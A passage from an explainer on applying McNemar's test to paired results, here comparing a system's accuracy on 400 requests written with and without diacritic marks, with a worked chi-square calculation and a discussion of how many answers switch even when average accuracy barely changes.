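| **Marked: wrong** | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| **Total** | 328 | 72 | 400 |

Accuracy is 88% with marks and 82% without them. The 340 requests with the same outcome in both forms do not affect the test. Of the other 60, *b* = 42 became wrong when the marks were missing and *c* = 18 became correct. If spelling had no systematic effect, each direction should have about 30. The test statistic is:

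χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (42 − 18)² / 60 = 9.6

A difference at least this large would occur by chance about twice in 1,000 tests. The estimated loss is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10. If fewer than about 25 decisions change, an exact binomial test is more reliable than this formula.

Suppose instead that 32 answers had become wrong and 28 correct. Accuracy would differ by only one point, and χ² would be 0.27, well within chance. Yet 60 of the 400 answers, or 15%, would have switched between correct and wrong. If running the marked form twice switched only 2% of the answers, most of those 60 changes would come from the spelling, and users who leave out the marks would often get a different answer even though average accuracy barely changed.
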